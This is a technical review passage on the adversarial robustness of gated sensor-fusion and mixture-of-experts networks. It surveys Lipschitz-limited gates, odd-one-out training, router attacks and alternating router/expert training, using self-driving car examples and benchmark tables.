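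$$\Big\|\tfrac{1}{4}\,\big(f_1(x) - f_2(x)\big)\,(s_1 - s_2)\Big\|$$

A router is therefore most dangerous where it is undecided between two experts that give very different answers.

In sensor fusion each score depends on its own stream, which changes both terms. If only x_k changes, the slope is at most

$$\|\nabla_{x_k} f(x)\| \;\le\; w_k\, \ell_k \;+\; \Big\|\sum_i w_i\, h_i(x_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g})\Big\|$$

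Here ℓ_k is the Lipschitz constant of the attacked stream's score, g_i is the rate at which the altered reading changes stream i's raw gate output, and ḡ is the weighted average of these rates. The first term is smaller than in a mixture of experts because the other streams never receive the altered reading.

The second term is less reassuring. Training may lead experts to agree where the router is undecided, but an attack on one sensor makes them disagree. In the car with a camera and a LiDAR, the scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are 0.1 apart before the attack. Pushing the camera's score to −1 makes them 1.8 apart, so the same shift in the gate changes the output 18 times as much.

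### Routing changes on ImageNet

In 2022 Puigcerver and colleagues also tested how much changes in routing harm an image classifier. They compared a vision transformer with a version in which every second feedforward layer had 32 experts, two of them active for each image patch. The router switches abruptly between experts, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. They trained both models on 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD.

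| Model | Operations per image (billions) | Error on clean ImageNet images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| With 32 experts | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| Larger ordinary transformer | 17.9 | 17.2% |

Over a wide range of attack budgets, the model with experts had a lower error than the ordinary transformer and about the same error as the larger transformer. The comparison with the ordinary transformer slightly favours the model with experts, because it used 39% more computation.

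The attacks changed the routing considerably. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the overlap between the experts active before and after an attack, using a scale where 0 means no change and replacing one of two experts counts as 0.67. In the first layer with experts, the change reached nearly 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size and ran for 100 steps. Accuracy held up anyway, so they suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary compute similar things. Results on ImageNet support this reading, since all versions with more than two experts did about equally well under attack.

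These attacks followed gradients to maximise the classification error, but gradients do not capture the jumps that occur when a hard router switches experts. An attack that searched for boundaries between disagreeing experts might have done more damage. Puigcerver and colleagues added the router's load-balancing penalties to the attack's objective, but this did not make the attack significantly more effective. Stable routing does not fix the experts' own weaknesses, so some defences alternate between training the router and training the experts.

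This kind of redundancy is harder to arrange between sensors. Two experts that read the same image can learn the same function, but a car carries both a camera and a LiDAR because they provide different information.

### Small and large perturbations of the camera

Suppose the gate of the car with two sensors has a slope of 0.5 and starts with equal weights. The attacker pushes the camera's score to −1 and moves as much weight to the camera as the slope allows:

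| Length of the perturbation | Most weight that can move | Highest camera weight | Fused score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any, with fixed weights | 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.82 |

A slope of 0.2 keeps the gate from making the result much worse. A slope of 0.8 gives the same result as the unrestricted gate that raised the camera's weight to 0.9, and a slope of 1.0 allows the camera to receive all the weight.

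The table assumes that even the smaller perturbation can push the score to −1. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of its own, it cannot fall that far. With a constant of 2, a perturbation of 0.2 lowers the camera's score only from 0.9 to 0.5, and the fused score stays at 0.62 or above. How large the perturbation must be before the car may fail to brake then depends on the gate:

| Gate | Perturbation that can bring the fused score to zero |
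| --- | --- |
| No limit on the weights | 0.45 |
| Slope of 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Slope of 0.5 and a cap of 0.6 on the camera | 0.72 |
| Weights fixed at 0.5 | 0.85 |

The slope limit alone raises the safe perturbation by about a quarter. The cap raises it further by holding the camera's weight at 0.6 once the perturbation passes 0.2, when the slope limit alone would let the weight go higher.

Limiting the gate's slope also helps in the night-driving example, where capping the attacked radar's weight did not. With a slope limit of 0.5, a radar perturbation of 0.2 can move only 0.1 of the weight from the LiDAR to the camera, which lowers the fused score from 0.67 to 0.54. The car fails to brake only if more than about 0.52 of the weight moves, which takes a perturbation larger than 1.

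A large physical attack, such as a laser that adds a phantom car to the LiDAR data, changes the reading so much that a slope limit of 0.5 allows the gate to assign any weight. A cap on the weight still applies, because it does not depend on the size of the change.

The two limits fit into one gate. Projecting the weights onto the set that respects the cap cannot increase the Euclidean distance between two lists of weights, so the gate's constant stays as low as before. Let c be the cap, t the threshold at which the designer clips the scores, ℓ the Lipschitz constant of the attacked stream's score and ε the length of the perturbation. Let M be the most weight that the cap and floor leave free to move, and S the spread of the original clipped scores. Then

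$$|f(x') - f(x)| \;\le\; \min(2t,\, \ell\epsilon)\,\min(c,\, w_k + \lambda\epsilon) \;+\; \min(M,\, \lambda\epsilon)\, S$$

Each factor apart from S is the smaller of a fixed limit and a limit that grows with the perturbation. For the two-sensor car, with a perturbation of 0.2 and a score constant of 2, the bound is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25. This is below the car's margin of 0.85, so the car brakes. Clipping and a cap of 0.6 on the camera alone would give a bound above 1.2, which exceeds the margin and so gives no guarantee. However large the perturbation, the bound never exceeds 2tc + MS, while a slope limit without a cap or clipping gives no useful bound as the perturbation grows.

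### How long an invisible perturbation is

A perturbation that a person would barely notice can have a large Euclidean length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each by 8/256 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has a length of about 12. A slope of 0.5 would let that attack move all the weight. Limiting the attack to moving 0.1 of the weight would require a slope of about 0.008.

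A gate with such a low slope can still respond to large changes in the image. If darkness lowers every pixel value by 0.3, the change has a length of about 116, and the gate can shift up to 0.96 of the weight. A patch of dirt that covers 5% of the image and changes the values there by 0.5 has a length of about 43, which allows a shift of up to 0.36. In principle, a single gate can therefore react strongly to darkness and hardly at all to an invisible attack, but it reacts less well to faults that affect a small part of the image.

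A designer can control only the computed bound on the gate's slope, which may be higher than the true slope. If the bound is ten times too high, a gate built to satisfy it can move only about 0.1 of the weight in the dark. One remedy is to measure the slope directly against a per-pixel limit instead of converting between the two norms. The review describes LipMIP, an integer-programming method that computes Lipschitz constants of this kind exactly for ReLU networks, though the computation can become prohibitive as networks grow.

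The general theory does not settle how much a low Lipschitz constant reduces clean accuracy. Puigcerver and colleagues cite Bubeck and Sellke's result that a network with P parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(ND/P) to memorise N data points of dimension D. A limit too strict for the network's size must therefore worsen the fit to the training data. However, Luo and colleagues present bounds in which a smaller constant narrows the gap between errors on training data and on new data. A designer has to measure which effect is larger, ideally by training the same gate with and without the limit.

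### Two fusion networks with Lipschitz limits

Altinses and Schwung (2025), in *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders*, applied these tools to a fusion network for industrial robots. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of features and then reconstructs the input from them. Theirs has one encoder and one decoder per stream, with a fusion step in between. The fusion step compares the features v_i of each stream with those of every other stream and turns the comparisons into weights:

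$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} (W_i v_i)^\top (W_j v_j)$$

The fused result concatenates all the α_i v_i. Altinses and Schwung prove that its Lipschitz constant is at most 4M²R², where M is the largest spectral norm of the matrices W_i and R is the greatest length of the features. To keep the constant small, they scale the features to length one, apply spectral normalisation to the matrices, divide the comparisons by the square root of the number of features, and penalise large matrix entries during training.

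With M and R equal to 1, the bound is 4, which is higher than the constant for joining the features. The division lowers the bound below that constant, to about 0.24 for the 288 features in the experiments. However, scaling the features to length one makes the slope steep again for a sensor whose features are close to zero, and the bound does not account for this scaling.

They tested the network on three simulated robot datasets and on RoboMNIST, recordings of a real robot arm. On the real data, the reconstruction errors on test samples were:

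| Fusion | Camera and arm sensors | Camera, arm sensors and WiFi signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of features | 0.259 | 1.317 |
| Joined features | 0.338 | 1.529 |
| Attention with Lipschitz limits | 0.024 | 0.352 |

The limits clearly did not prevent accurate reconstruction. But the table does not show how much they reduced accuracy, since Altinses and Schwung did not report the error of the same attention without them. A lower constant does not by itself explain the low error, because joining features has a lower theoretical constant than summing them but did worse on this dataset.

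Altinses and Schwung did not test the network against an attacker. They injected faults to see whether the faults would show up in the features, and the limited attention separated faulty from clean samples best. They leave systematic tests with missing or corrupted streams to future work. They measured the Lipschitz constants from random samples, which can miss the steepest point, so the measured values cannot serve as guarantees.

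A follow-up paper deals with a conflict that any slow gate faces. A network that should notice a fault must react to it, and one that should tolerate a fault must not. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, express the first requirement as an inequality. If a fault changes the reading by n and the features must move by at least d to reveal it, the Lipschitz constant has to be at least

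$$L \;\ge\; \frac{d}{\|n\|}$$

The same holds for a gate. To cut a tampered camera's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 in response to a perturbation of length 0.2, a gate needs a slope of at least 2, four times the slope in the car example. A slow gate therefore prevents an attacker from raising a stream's weight much with a small perturbation, but it also cannot lower the weight of a slightly altered stream by much.

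Their solution assigns the two jobs to different parts. The encoders learn from clean data only, so that faults remain visible in the features. A detector then classifies the features as clean or faulty. Clean features go straight to the decoders, while faulty ones first pass through a corrector trained towards a low Lipschitz constant. To make selected layers more sensitive, training triples their gradients. It also limits the overall size of each update. The estimated Lipschitz constants were above 2 for the detector and around 0.01 for the corrector. The corrector's estimate probably does not capture its full sensitivity, because a true constant of 0.01 would shrink the difference between any two samples to at most a hundredth of its size, and the frozen decoders could hardly reconstruct both samples from what remains.

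On simulated pick-and-place data with injected faults, the reconstruction error was 0.0052 with the Lipschitz measures, 0.0065 without them and 0.0084 for the best rival method. On two simulated welding stations, the lead over the best rival was smaller, about 15% and 10%. The version without the measures lacked the normalisation, the gradient limit and the amplification together, so their separate effects are unknown.

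The detector rarely raised a false alarm, but it classified 16% of sensor faults and 14% of camera faults as clean. Altinses and Schwung attribute the misses to faults small enough to look like normal variation. Shifting the training towards better correction lowered detection accuracy from 98% to 84.5%, as the inequality would suggest. The network uses the detector's all-or-nothing switch instead of a fusion weight for each stream, and that switch has no finite Lipschitz constant. The tests again used simulated faults and no attacker. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that the detector classifies as clean, because these bypass the corrector.

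## Training the gate to identify the attacked stream

A gate with a low slope cannot take much weight away from a camera whose image has changed only slightly. Adversarial training allows a steeper slope and trains the gate on attacked inputs to shift weight away from the attacked sensor. To limit this training to the fusion stage, a designer freezes the encoders and trains only the gate and the layers that combine the features.

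### Two targets for the training attack

The designer has to choose what the altered inputs should maximise. One choice is the task loss, as in the single-source attack on stream i. The other is the change in the fusion weights that altering stream i causes:

$$\delta_{\text{gate}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \big\|w(x_i+\delta,\,x_{-i}) - w(x)\big\|$$

The two objectives can lead to very different inputs. In the example of the car with two sensors, the camera scores 0.9, the LiDAR scores 0.8 and each has half the weight. An image that moves all the weight to the LiDAR does very well on the gate objective but only lowers the fused score from 0.85 to 0.80. If an image instead pushes the camera's score to −1 without moving the weights, the gate objective doesn't improve, but the fused score drops to −0.1 and the car fails to brake.

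Training against the gate objective rewards keeping the weights unchanged, so a gate with constant weights is a perfect solution. The result resembles a Lipschitz gate without the guarantee, and it has the same drawback. Training against the task loss instead allows any shift in the weights that leads to the right answer.

Researchers have tested the gate objective on mixtures of experts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, used a router that sends each video clip to one of four experts. Their router attack pushes the clip away from the expert it would normally go to and towards the one the router ranks lowest. It also maximises the change in the router's output relative to the change in the video. Their defence has three steps in each round of training: it trains the router against router attacks, then the weak experts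 that those attacks expose, then the whole network. The table shows accuracy in percent on UCF101, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel:

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Three-step training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.2 | 54.3 |
| PGD on the task loss | 19.2 | 36.4 |
| Router only | 18.2 | 51.9 |
| Router and task loss together | 6.2 | 34.0 |

Attacking the router alone did as much damage as attacking the whole network, and combining the two attacks did far more. A plain PGD attack on the router left accuracy at about 42%, which would have made the router look fairly safe, but stronger attacks did much more damage. After the three-step training, the router's measured sensitivity under attack fell from 262 to 0.8.

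All four experts in that network read the same altered video, so the router can't switch to one with clean input, and it is sensible to train it to barely change its weights under attack. In a car, the same training could leave an attacked camera with its full weight. Nobody seems to have published a test of the gate objective on separate sensors.

### The odd-one-out network

Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the fusion stage on the task loss and a second loss for identifying which stream was attacked. They started from an already trained network whose encoders turn the k inputs into features z₁ to z_k. They added a small odd-one-out network, o, which takes all the features as input and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that each stream has been altered, and the last is the probability that none has.

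The fusion layer also has k + 1 parts. Each of the first k fusion operations, e₁ to e_k, is a shallow network that joins the features of every stream except one. The last operation uses all of them. The layer weights their outputs by the odd-one-out probabilities:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Stream i feeds every operation except e_i, so the operations that use it have a total weight of 1 − o_i. If the odd-one-out network assigns probability 1 to the camera having been altered, the camera's features contribute nothing to the sum.

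For each training sample, the procedure is:

1. Compute the features of the clean inputs. Add the task loss and the odd-one-out loss, −log o_{k+1}, which is small if the network recognises the inputs as clean.
2. Attack stream 1 with PGD, using the task loss of the complete network, including the odd-one-out network in its current state. Compute the altered features, then add the task loss and −log o₁.
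3. Do the same for each remaining stream, leaving the others clean each time.
4. Add up all the losses and update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

The attacker never maximises the odd-one-out loss directly. But misleading the odd-one-out network usually raises the task loss, so PGD may still find perturbations that mislead that network.

Suppose a car has three sensors and each fusion operation averages the scores it receives. The attacker pushes the camera's score to −1, while the LiDAR gives 0.8 and the radar 0.7. If the odd-one-out network puts 0.90 on the camera, 0.03 on the LiDAR, 0.02 on the radar and 0.05 on "none", the fused score is 0.68 and the car brakes. If the altered image makes the network swap the values for the camera and the LiDAR, the fused score is −0.11 and the car does not brake.

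Freezing the encoders saves only some of the work, because PGD still has to send gradients through them to reach the raw input. Ten steps on each of three streams take 30 backward passes per sample. The share of parameters that still need training was about 3% on KITTI (6.8 million of 208 million) and 5% on the film reviews, but 65% on EPIC-Kitchens, where the fusion network is larger than the encoders.

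### Results under attack

Yang and colleagues compared the defence with a network that simply joins the features and trains on clean data, and with two earlier fusion designs that they trained on attacked inputs. One is the latent ensemble layer of Kim and Ghosh, the other a gate like that of Kim and colleagues. The oracle is a network trained without the attacked stream, which requires knowing in advance which stream that is. Every attack was white-box, meaning that it used full knowledge of the network, defence included, with the same methods and budgets as against the averaging system. Cars are scored by average precision at moderate difficulty, and the other two tasks by percentage correct:

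| Task and attacked stream | Joined features | Latent ensemble, attacked inputs | Gate, attacked inputs | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI cars, none | 93.5 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 | |
| Camera | 14.3 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 6.8 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 9.4 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions, none | 30.2 | 30.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | |
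| Picture | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Motion | 0.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Sound | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| MOSI film reviews, none | 79.8 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 82.0 | |
| Sound | 56.9 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Video | 51.2 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Text | 39.5 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

When the camera was attacked on KITTI, the gate with adversarial training alone closed a little over half of the performance gap between the undefended network and the oracle. The odd-one-out design closed most of the rest. It also did better in all the other rows with an attack, often by a wide margin.

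It is less clear which part of the design produces the robustness. The *Supplementary Materials* of Yang, Lin and colleagues include a control in which random outputs replace those of the odd-one-out network. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy under attack fell to zero, and on KITTI with the camera attacked, precision for cars fell to 17.9, so on those tasks the defence depends on finding the right stream. On the film reviews, however, accuracy with random outputs was 74.5% when the sound was attacked, slightly above the real defence's 73.2%, and only 3 points below it when the text was attacked. Much of the robustness there must come from other parts of the training. There is also no run that gives the ordinary gate the same labels for the attacked stream, which would separate the effect of the labels from that of the k + 1 fusion operations.

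According to the abstract, the defence does not degrade performance on clean data, but precision on KITTI fell from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars and by about 2 points each for pedestrians and cyclists. Yang and colleagues say the difference is not significant, because over three splits of the validation data the scores for cars were 92.8 ± 1.3 without the defence and 91.3 ± 2.7 with it. Three splits are too few to rule out a real loss of a point or two. Still, the loss is small compared with the gain of 70 points or more under attack, and the clean scores on the other two tasks rose slightly.

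On the film reviews, adversarial training of the whole network, encoders included, was 0.4 to 3.8 points more accurate under attack than the odd-one-out defence, but only 61.2% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 82.0%. This baseline is suspect, however, because it scored 74.4% when the sound was attacked, 13 points higher than on clean inputs. A worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy, since the attacker could leave the input alone. Either the attack failed to find harmful changes or the network had learned to exploit traces of the attack.

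### Excluding a stream or capping it

Weight caps and odd-one-out training give conflicting advice about a suspect sensor. The odd-one-out network can reduce its weight to zero and let the other sensors take over. A floor forbids the first step, and a low cap forbids the second. With the camera's score again at −1, the three-sensor car gives these fused scores, depending on whether the gate turns down the right sensor:

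| Gate | Turns down the camera | Turns down the LiDAR by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excludes one sensor and averages the rest | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Cap of 0.42 on every sensor | 0.47 | just above 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Excluding a stream gives the largest margin if the gate is right, but the car fails to brake if the gate is wrong. With the cap, the margin is smaller but the car brakes in both cases.

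A car with only three sensors cannot have both. To exclude one sensor completely, the remaining two need half the weight each, so the cap must be at least 0.5, while the safe limit for this car was 0.42. In general, exclusion requires a cap of at least 1/(K − 1), and safety requires a cap below s/(1 + s), where s is the lowest clean score. Both are possible only if

$$s > \frac{1}{K-2}$$

With three sensors, s would have to exceed 1, which is out of range. With four, s has to exceed 0.5, and a cap of one third would let the gate exclude any one sensor while still protecting against the gate's own mistakes. As before, this assumes clipped scores and a single attacked sensor.

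For a three-sensor car, the choice depends on how often an attacker can make the gate pick the wrong stream. Yang and colleagues measured how often the odd-one-out network was right; guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### What the streams have in common

The measured rates differ a lot between tasks, and they roughly follow how much the streams repeat each other. The last two columns compare the best single stream with all three together, using networks trained and tested on clean data:

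| Task | Clean inputs recognised as clean | Attacked stream identified | Best single stream | All three streams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI cars | 96.2% | 93.5% to 98.2% | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| MOSI film reviews | 94.8% | 86.4% to 95.3% | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions | 66.8% | 73.4% to 88.6% | 19.0 | 30.2 |

On KITTI, the camera alone finds cars almost as well as all three streams together, so an altered stream contradicts two others that each contain nearly all the information needed. In the kitchen videos, each stream holds information that the others lack. The picture was the hardest attacked stream to identify, at 73.4%, and it is also the best source for naming the object. Motion and sound may show that somebody is washing something, but they offer little evidence that the picture has been altered from a plate to a pan. The defence also reached only 77% of the oracle's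 score when the picture was attacked, compared with 93% when motion was attacked.

The odd-one-out network also raised a false alarm on a third of the clean kitchen videos. Accuracy on clean videos did not fall, perhaps because the network often spread its probabilities over several fusion operations instead of excluding one stream outright. These are only three tasks, and they differ in more than redundancy; EPIC-Kitchens, for example, has far more possible answers.

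Yang and colleagues found that the simpler approach of comparing the streams' conclusions, as the car does with its obstacle scores, worked less well than using richer features on all three tasks. They tested it by giving the odd-one-out network the class scores or boxes from single-stream networks. On EPIC-Kitchens, this version identified an attacked motion stream only 41.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% using the features.

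None of this proves that the network compares the streams. It may have learned to recognise features of an input altered by PGD, which it could do from one stream alone. The published results do not include a test that replaces one stream with a clean recording from a different sample. This would distinguish the two explanations, because only a network that compares streams should detect the mismatch.

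The distinction is crucial with two sensors, because comparing them cannot show which one is right. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They attacked five camera-radar networks with blur, lens distortion and altered radar points. Attacks on the camera did much more damage than attacks on the radar, which they attribute to the networks' heavy reliance on camera features.

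They suggest using time as a third witness. A model would predict the present scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion, and the gate would turn down whichever sensor departs further from the prediction. The gate would divide its weight among a camera-only pathway, one dominated by radar and one that fuses both, much like the k + 1 fusion operations with k = 2. Zhou and colleagues also propose different training labels. If L_j is the task loss of pathway j on a training sample, the target weight is

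$$\alpha_j^* = \frac{e^{-L_j/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{-L_m/\tau}}$$

where τ sets how strongly the best pathway dominates. The label then depends on which pathway gave the best answer instead of which stream was altered, so the gate need not discard a stream whose alteration did no harm. They present all of this as a design and have not built or tested it. An attacker could also corrupt the prediction by altering many frames in a row.

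### Attacks outside the training set

Odd-one-out training assumes that only one stream is attacked. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack on two streams at once. It combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR returns, timed so that both sensors report the same nonexistent object. The experiments emulated the resulting camera boxes and LiDAR points without reproducing the full attack hardware. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, proposes the same combination. In a car that also has radar, the radar would be the odd one out, so a gate that trusts the majority would discard the only correct sensor.

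Even when only one stream is attacked, the attack may not resemble those used in training. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, using adversarial patches that make large changes to a small area of the image. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on small changes spread over the whole input and list physical attacks as future work.

In their supplement, Yang and colleagues report other digital attacks on EPIC-Kitchens, and their defence held up well. When the attacker altered a stream's features directly, the defence still got 20.8% to 23.5% of the actions right, against at most 14.2% for the adversarially trained gate. But the clean scores in that test and in the test of targeted attacks differ from those in the main results, which suggests that they retrained the networks for each attack. Only the transfer attack, which uses a perturbation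 computed on a single-stream classifier, was clearly absent from training. It is also the weakest of the attacks, and the two older fusion designs, once trained on attacked inputs, resisted it almost as well.

A later method shows how misleading success against the training attack can be. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, add a penalty to adversarial training for each stream whose features strongly affect the loss:

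$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \beta \sum_m \big\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\big\|$$

where x_m stands for the features of stream m and β sets the strength. They also tried multiplying each term by the length of the features. In one setup on CMU-MOSEI, a set of opinion videos, that version kept 72.8% accuracy under PGD on the features, compared with 65.6% for the plain penalty. When PGD altered the raw inputs instead, its accuracy collapsed to 2.8%, while the plain penalty kept 53.7%. The attack budget was proportional to the length of the features, so the network could probably do well in the first test by shrinking them.

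The plain penalty is an alternative to finding the attacked stream. It reduces the harm that an attack on any stream can do, without excluding any stream. In principle it works with two streams, but the results with two were poor. On AV-MNIST, under strong attacks on the features of both streams, it raised accuracy from 0.4–1.8% to 3.1–11.1%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with the odd-one-out defence.

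Both methods train on attacks against every stream, and evidence supports this. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* found that attacking only the most vulnerable stream during training gave lower robustness with all four training algorithms. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), which studied cameras and LiDARs, found that training against attacks on one sensor made the network easier to attack through the other, and often through the same sensor too. Training against attacks on both at once helped only slightly, but Li and colleagues still cite the harm from single-sensor training as the reason to train on several streams.

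Another way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train only on harmless inputs. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowGuard, which learns how images and text normally agree in models that combine them and flags departures from that pattern. It cut the success rate of unseen attacks from over 90% to under 15%. But FlowGuard only detects that an input is harmful, whereas a gate must also identify which sensor to turn down.

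The majority is not always reliable, either. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) trains a router for graph data in nearly the opposite way to odd-one-out learning. When its experts disagree, training lowers the router's confidence in those that agree with each other and directs the router towards the others. Every expert in this system receives the altered input, so the few robust experts may be the ones that disagree with the rest.

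There seems to be no independent replication of the odd-one-out defence, and no published attempt to break it with a stronger attack. Ten steps of PGD are a mild test by current standards. A harder test would use more steps and many starting points, and would add a term to the attack's objective that rewards making the gate identify a clean stream as the attacked one, since that mistake is the most harmful to the car.

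## Whether a robust gate is enough when the rest of the network is not

The odd-one-out defence trains the gate and the fusion layers but leaves the encoders as fragile as before. Its success suggests a broader claim, that a designer who secures the gate has secured the system. That claim needs three premises:

1. An attack succeeds by misdirecting the gate.
2. A gate trained on attacked inputs keeps its weights under attack.
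3. If the weights stay the same, so does the prediction.

The equal-weight system of Yang, Lin and colleagues contradicts the last premise, because PGD reduced its accuracy on kitchen videos to zero even though its weights were fixed. But that system had no adversarial training, so it does not show how much a secure gate adds or what else needs training. The most detailed evidence comes from mixtures of experts, where researchers have attacked and trained the router and the experts separately.

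### Attacks that bypass the router

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, used a router that sends each image to one of four experts. Each expert is a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and the task is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed one attack with the router's weights held at their clean values, and another with the experts' outputs held at theirs. In both cases they then fed the altered image to the complete network. Without any defence, the network classified 92.1% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the results were:

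| Target of the attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts only | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Router only | 54.7% | 55.2% |
| Whole network | 52.5% | 14.3% |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. On this network, an attacker can do nearly the maximum damage while ignoring the router.

The last row must overstate the network's robustness. An attack on the whole network could use the same altered images as the attack on the experts, so a good search would leave at most 3% accuracy. The search probably got stuck because gradients don't capture this router's abrupt switches between experts. A test of a gated network should therefore include attacks on each part and report the lowest accuracy.

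In the video networks of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, attacking the router alone did about as much damage as PGD on the whole network. But those networks had already been adversarially trained, which may have hardened the experts the router usually picks and left the others weak. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained their own network adversarially. Late in training, clean accuracy suddenly dropped by over 20% and robust accuracy by over 10%, which they attribute to the router switching to a weaker expert. So an attacker gains little by targeting the gate while all the experts are fragile, but gains more once some experts are much stronger than others.

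### Correct routes and wrong answers

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) directly tests what a robust router achieves. Each convolutional layer of the network has its own router, which picks one of two experts, each made up of half the layer's channels. The chosen experts form a pathway through the network.

They first trained this network on clean images. Then they froze the experts and trained only the routers adversarially. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 design, under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255:

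| Network | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Routers and experts trained on clean images | 0% |
| One fixed selection of channels, chosen for robustness | 20.04% |
| Routers trained adversarially, experts frozen | 37.64% |
| Small dense network, trained adversarially | 47.68% |

Going from 0% to 37.64% without changing any expert weights is a large gain. Some combinations of channels are evidently less fragile than others, and the routers learned to find them for each image. Even so, the result was 10 points worse than training the small dense network, which has no router and is only as large as one pathway.

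Chen and colleagues then checked how often the attack had changed the choice of expert in any layer. All routes stayed the same for 76.27% of the attacked images, so the routers were fairly stable. The network withstood the attack in both respects, with the same routes and a correct prediction, for only 31.74%. The other two shares below follow from the robust accuracy of 37.64%, if it comes from the same run:

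| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All routes unchanged | 31.7% | 44.5% |
| At least one route changed | 5.9% | 17.8% |

When the routes did not change, the prediction was still wrong 58% of the time. About 70% of all errors appear to have occurred with the routes unchanged, though some of these images may have been misclassified before the attack.

Zhang and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain this. It gives a perturbation size ε below which no attack can change the predicted class:

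$$\epsilon = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{\sum_i \big(2\,r_i + a_i(x)\,(L_i^{y} + L_i^{j})\big)}$$

F_y is the network's score for the correct class and F_j its score for a rival, both between 0 and 1. The router gives expert i the weight a_i, which has the Lipschitz constant r_i. The constants L_i^y and L_i^j describe how fast that expert's scores for the two classes can change. (A simpler version in the same paper leaves out the rise in the rival's score, which makes its ε too large.)

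Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6, two experts have equal weights, every r is 1 and every L is 2. Then ε is 0.075. Dividing either the router's or the experts' constants by ten raises ε to only 0.136, while dividing both raises it to 0.75. The larger term in the sum limits ε, so once the gate is robust, improving it further gains almost nothing until the experts improve too.

### Training routers and experts in turn

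Training the experts adversarially as well, starting from the robust routers, improved robust accuracy further, but the routers then changed their choices under attack more often. Each router presumably takes as input features computed by earlier layers, so training the experts changes that input, and the router's earlier training no longer matches it.

Ordinary adversarial training, which trains everything at once, did not solve the problem. In the main experiments, it gave the network with experts a robust accuracy of 45.6%, compared with 48.1% for the small dense network.

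Chen and colleagues therefore proposed AdvMoE, which treats the training as two nested problems. If φ stands for the routers' parameters and ψ for the experts', the aim is

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\psi,\, \phi^*(\psi)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(\psi, \phi)$$

The loss 𝓛 adds the usual classification loss to a penalty on the largest change in the class probabilities that an attack can cause. The formula judges the experts by how well they do with routers that have adapted to them. Finding the best routers after every change to the experts would take far too long, so AdvMoE alternates between two short steps:

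1. Attack the current network on one batch of images and update the routers, with the experts frozen.
2. Attack the updated network on a different batch and update the experts, with the routers frozen.

The need to attack and update twice roughly doubles the cost of training. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, for two network designs:

| Network, all trained adversarially | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, PGD | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
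| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dense network | 50.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| Small dense network | 48.1 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 44.1 |
| Experts, trained all at once | 45.6 | 40.4 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| Experts, AdvMoE | 51.8 | 45.1 | 55.7 | 45.9 |

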